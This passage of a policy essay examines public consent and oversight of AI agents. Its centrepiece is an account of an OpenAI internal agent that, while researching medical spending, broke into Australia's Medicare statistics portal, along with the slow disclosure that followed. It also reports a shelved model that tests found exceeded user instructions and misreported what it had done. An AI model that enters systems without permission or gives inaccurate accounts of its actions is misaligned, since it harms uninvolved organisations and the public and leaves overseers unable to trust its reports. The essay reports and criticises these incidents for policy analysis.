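The public has also lost a source of information. In June officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on the models it reviews, according to Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued four federal agencies for details of the AI testing framework, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. In early November the administration was still refusing to release them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

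Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published report on how well a new model can break into computers might help criminals choose their tools. But officials could publish which models they review, who reviews them and what happens to a model that does badly. Critics who agree on little else have objected to the secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours free markets, thinks it violates the rule of law. Semafor reports a worry in the industry that companies outside the briefings may not take part because they know too little about the scheme.

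### The Medicare breach

The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was given the task of researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which Services Australia runs. It made the server follow instructions sent through the public reporting page. It also read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

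Services Australia was the direct victim, but most Australians deal with the agency, as Smalley and Greig (2026) note in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. Those Australians had no way of knowing that anything had happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs who knew what from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The last row of this table comes from Smalley and Greig.

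| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after reviewing past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal was vulnerable | 88 |
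| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it | 92 |
| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 96 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 96 days, and the government for the other 13. At least 29 of OpenAI's days came after its security team had documented the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but should have informed the people affected much sooner. Cruise's leaders had much less excuse in 2023, since they had a video of the crash. But in both cases the company decided what the authorities learned and when.

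Although Albanese called the direct effects minor, the government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations. The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" and recommended that the government consider making it compulsory to report AI safety incidents by a deadline. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. Ministers are also considering making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*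 (2026) reports that it is still unclear whether the breach broke any existing law.

Australians got most of their information through Parliament. A committee questioned OpenAI in public, and a minister released the emails because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them. But Parliament could act only after the event, and the planned rules would apply to companies that want to operate in Australia. OpenAI has customers there, so it has good reason to comply. A developer with no Australian business could train an agent abroad that reached the same portal, and would have much less reason to follow the rules.

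### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, the date of its apology in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that tests found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to give an accurate account of what it had done. These faults are worse for outsiders in combination, because an agent that enters a system without permission may also conceal it. OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters (2026) also reported that the model fell short of the company's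 standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Giving up a planned release costs money, so the decision is some evidence that OpenAI takes its tests seriously, though it's hard to say how much. Outsiders could confirm that the model wasn't released, but they depended on OpenAI and on what its researchers told journalists to know how it behaved in the tests and what standard it had to meet. If OpenAI lowered that standard next year, the public would see only a new product. (It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.) Shelving a model also doesn't by itself stop a company from using it internally, and the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal one.

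Outsiders could check somewhat more about the breach. Services Australia's staff independently confirmed that the portal was vulnerable, but they knew where to look only because OpenAI had told them. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five Australian government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Nobody outside the company can tell whether these are all the incidents. Austin's school buses, by contrast, had their own cameras, so the school district could count Waymo's violations itself.

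### What Americans say about AI in general

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in every one. This consistency is better evidence than any single poll because one badly worded question can't explain it. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, which Our World in Data also cites, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

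These answers do not determine what anyone should do about a particular agent. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still want a program that books train tickets. "Somewhat concerned" could describe a person who wants a ban or one who is only mildly uneasy. All these respondents were American, while the people exposed to OpenAI's agent in June were mostly Australian.

### Three views of consent

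The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the campaign group Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would stay until there is broad scientific agreement that such AI can be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It would not cover today's agents, which do not meet that definition, but applying the same conditions to them would reverse the current default, under which a company may release an agent unless somebody stops it. Requiring scientific agreement as well as public support guards against approval won through advertising.

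Some members of Congress would rather write limits into law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not passed. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that the bill covers much more than its name suggests. If Congress sets the limits, nobody has to measure public buy-in separately, and voters can remove legislators whose limits they dislike.

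On a more permissive view, the public has already consented. The argument runs:

1. Voters choose a government, which can restrict AI if they want it to.
2. Customers choose whether to use an agent, and a company that builds bad ones will lose them.
3. So when the government allows an agent and customers use it, the public has given as much consent as it gives for most other products.

The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that favours free markets, made a related case against licensing in May 2026. It argued that companies could voluntarily let CAISI test their models a few weeks before release, without a new law, and that any regulatory choke point would eventually become a tool of political power.

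The second premise leaves out bystanders such as Services Australia, which was not OpenAI's customer here. The first is more persuasive, since elected governments consent to many risks on people's behalf. But voters can hold a government to account only for what they can find out, and this government is keeping its rules for reviewing AI models secret. It also cannot speak for Australians. The think tank's fear of political abuse is reasonable, but the lack of a licensing law did not remove that risk. Officials used a law meant for exports to withdraw Anthropic's models, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether they were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Published criteria would at least have given Anthropic and the public a way to check the decision.

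### How anyone could measure buy-in

The statement sets no threshold for "strong" and no method of measuring it. Suppose it meant that two-thirds of adults approved of releasing a certain kind of agent. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast. Even if all the other adults approved of the release, nearly half of that 64% would also have to approve to reach two-thirds. This is possible, for the reason that the train tickets suggest, but a company could not assume it.

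A useful poll would ask a specific question, such as whether companies may release agents that spend money and send messages without supervision. It would also tell people what tests the agents have passed and who could withdraw them. The answers might depend heavily on those details, as answers to Horowitz's polls on autonomous weapons depended on whether the question mentioned an enemy that had them. Pollsters should therefore try several versions of the question. A citizens' jury could also hear both sides and explain its reasons. AI representatives could include many more people, but those people would have to rely on an AI agent to report their views on whether such agents can be trusted.

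The public must also be able to withdraw its support. A vote in 2026 would give little evidence of whether people accept agents that can do far more in 2027, so the public would have to vote again after a large change in capability or a serious incident. As with a citizens' jury, the results should inform a legislature's decision, not replace it.

An AI agent can reach websites in any country, so no single country's approval is enough, and a world referendum is unrealistic. A more practical rule would require developers to get permission from the owner of any system their agent tests itself against, whatever country the owner is in. This would protect much of what Australians wanted in June without asking them to vote on American software.

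### What robotaxis have that agents lack

A robotaxi only carries passengers on certain roads, so a parent can say what it should do near a school bus and an engineer can test whether it does. An AI agent told to "research medical spending" has no such limits on how it does the task. A rule against entering systems without permission is clear enough, but the agent has to follow it across the whole internet, and tests can cover only a small part of the internet.

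There is also no human benchmark for break-ins by agents, but the rate among human researchers is presumably close to zero, and it seems fair to expect the same of agents. Showing that an agent meets this standard would require a measure of exposure, like miles driven for cars. The right measure is the number of times an agent met a system that it had no permission to enter and could have tried to break into. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of agent runs in training and evaluation, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations. If "billions" is taken as two billion, that is about one organisation for every 20 million runs. This ratio is of little use, because most runs may never have come near an outsider's system, and several may have hit the same one. By the 3/n rule, three million relevant encounters without a break-in would put the rate below one in a million with 95% confidence,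 and software can run through that many much faster than a fleet of cars can drive 224 million miles. However, the encounters would have to resemble real websites, and someone outside the company would have to check the count.

California's DMV could take every driverless Cruise car off the state's roads with one order, under known rules. The American government has shown that it can take a model out of use, but it has not made clear what would lead it to do so again, and Australia's regulator is still only a plan. A regulator that could only halt sales would not have stopped the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because OpenAI was not selling it. To stop such an agent, a regulator would also need authority over training and internal tests, as California has over robotaxi tests.
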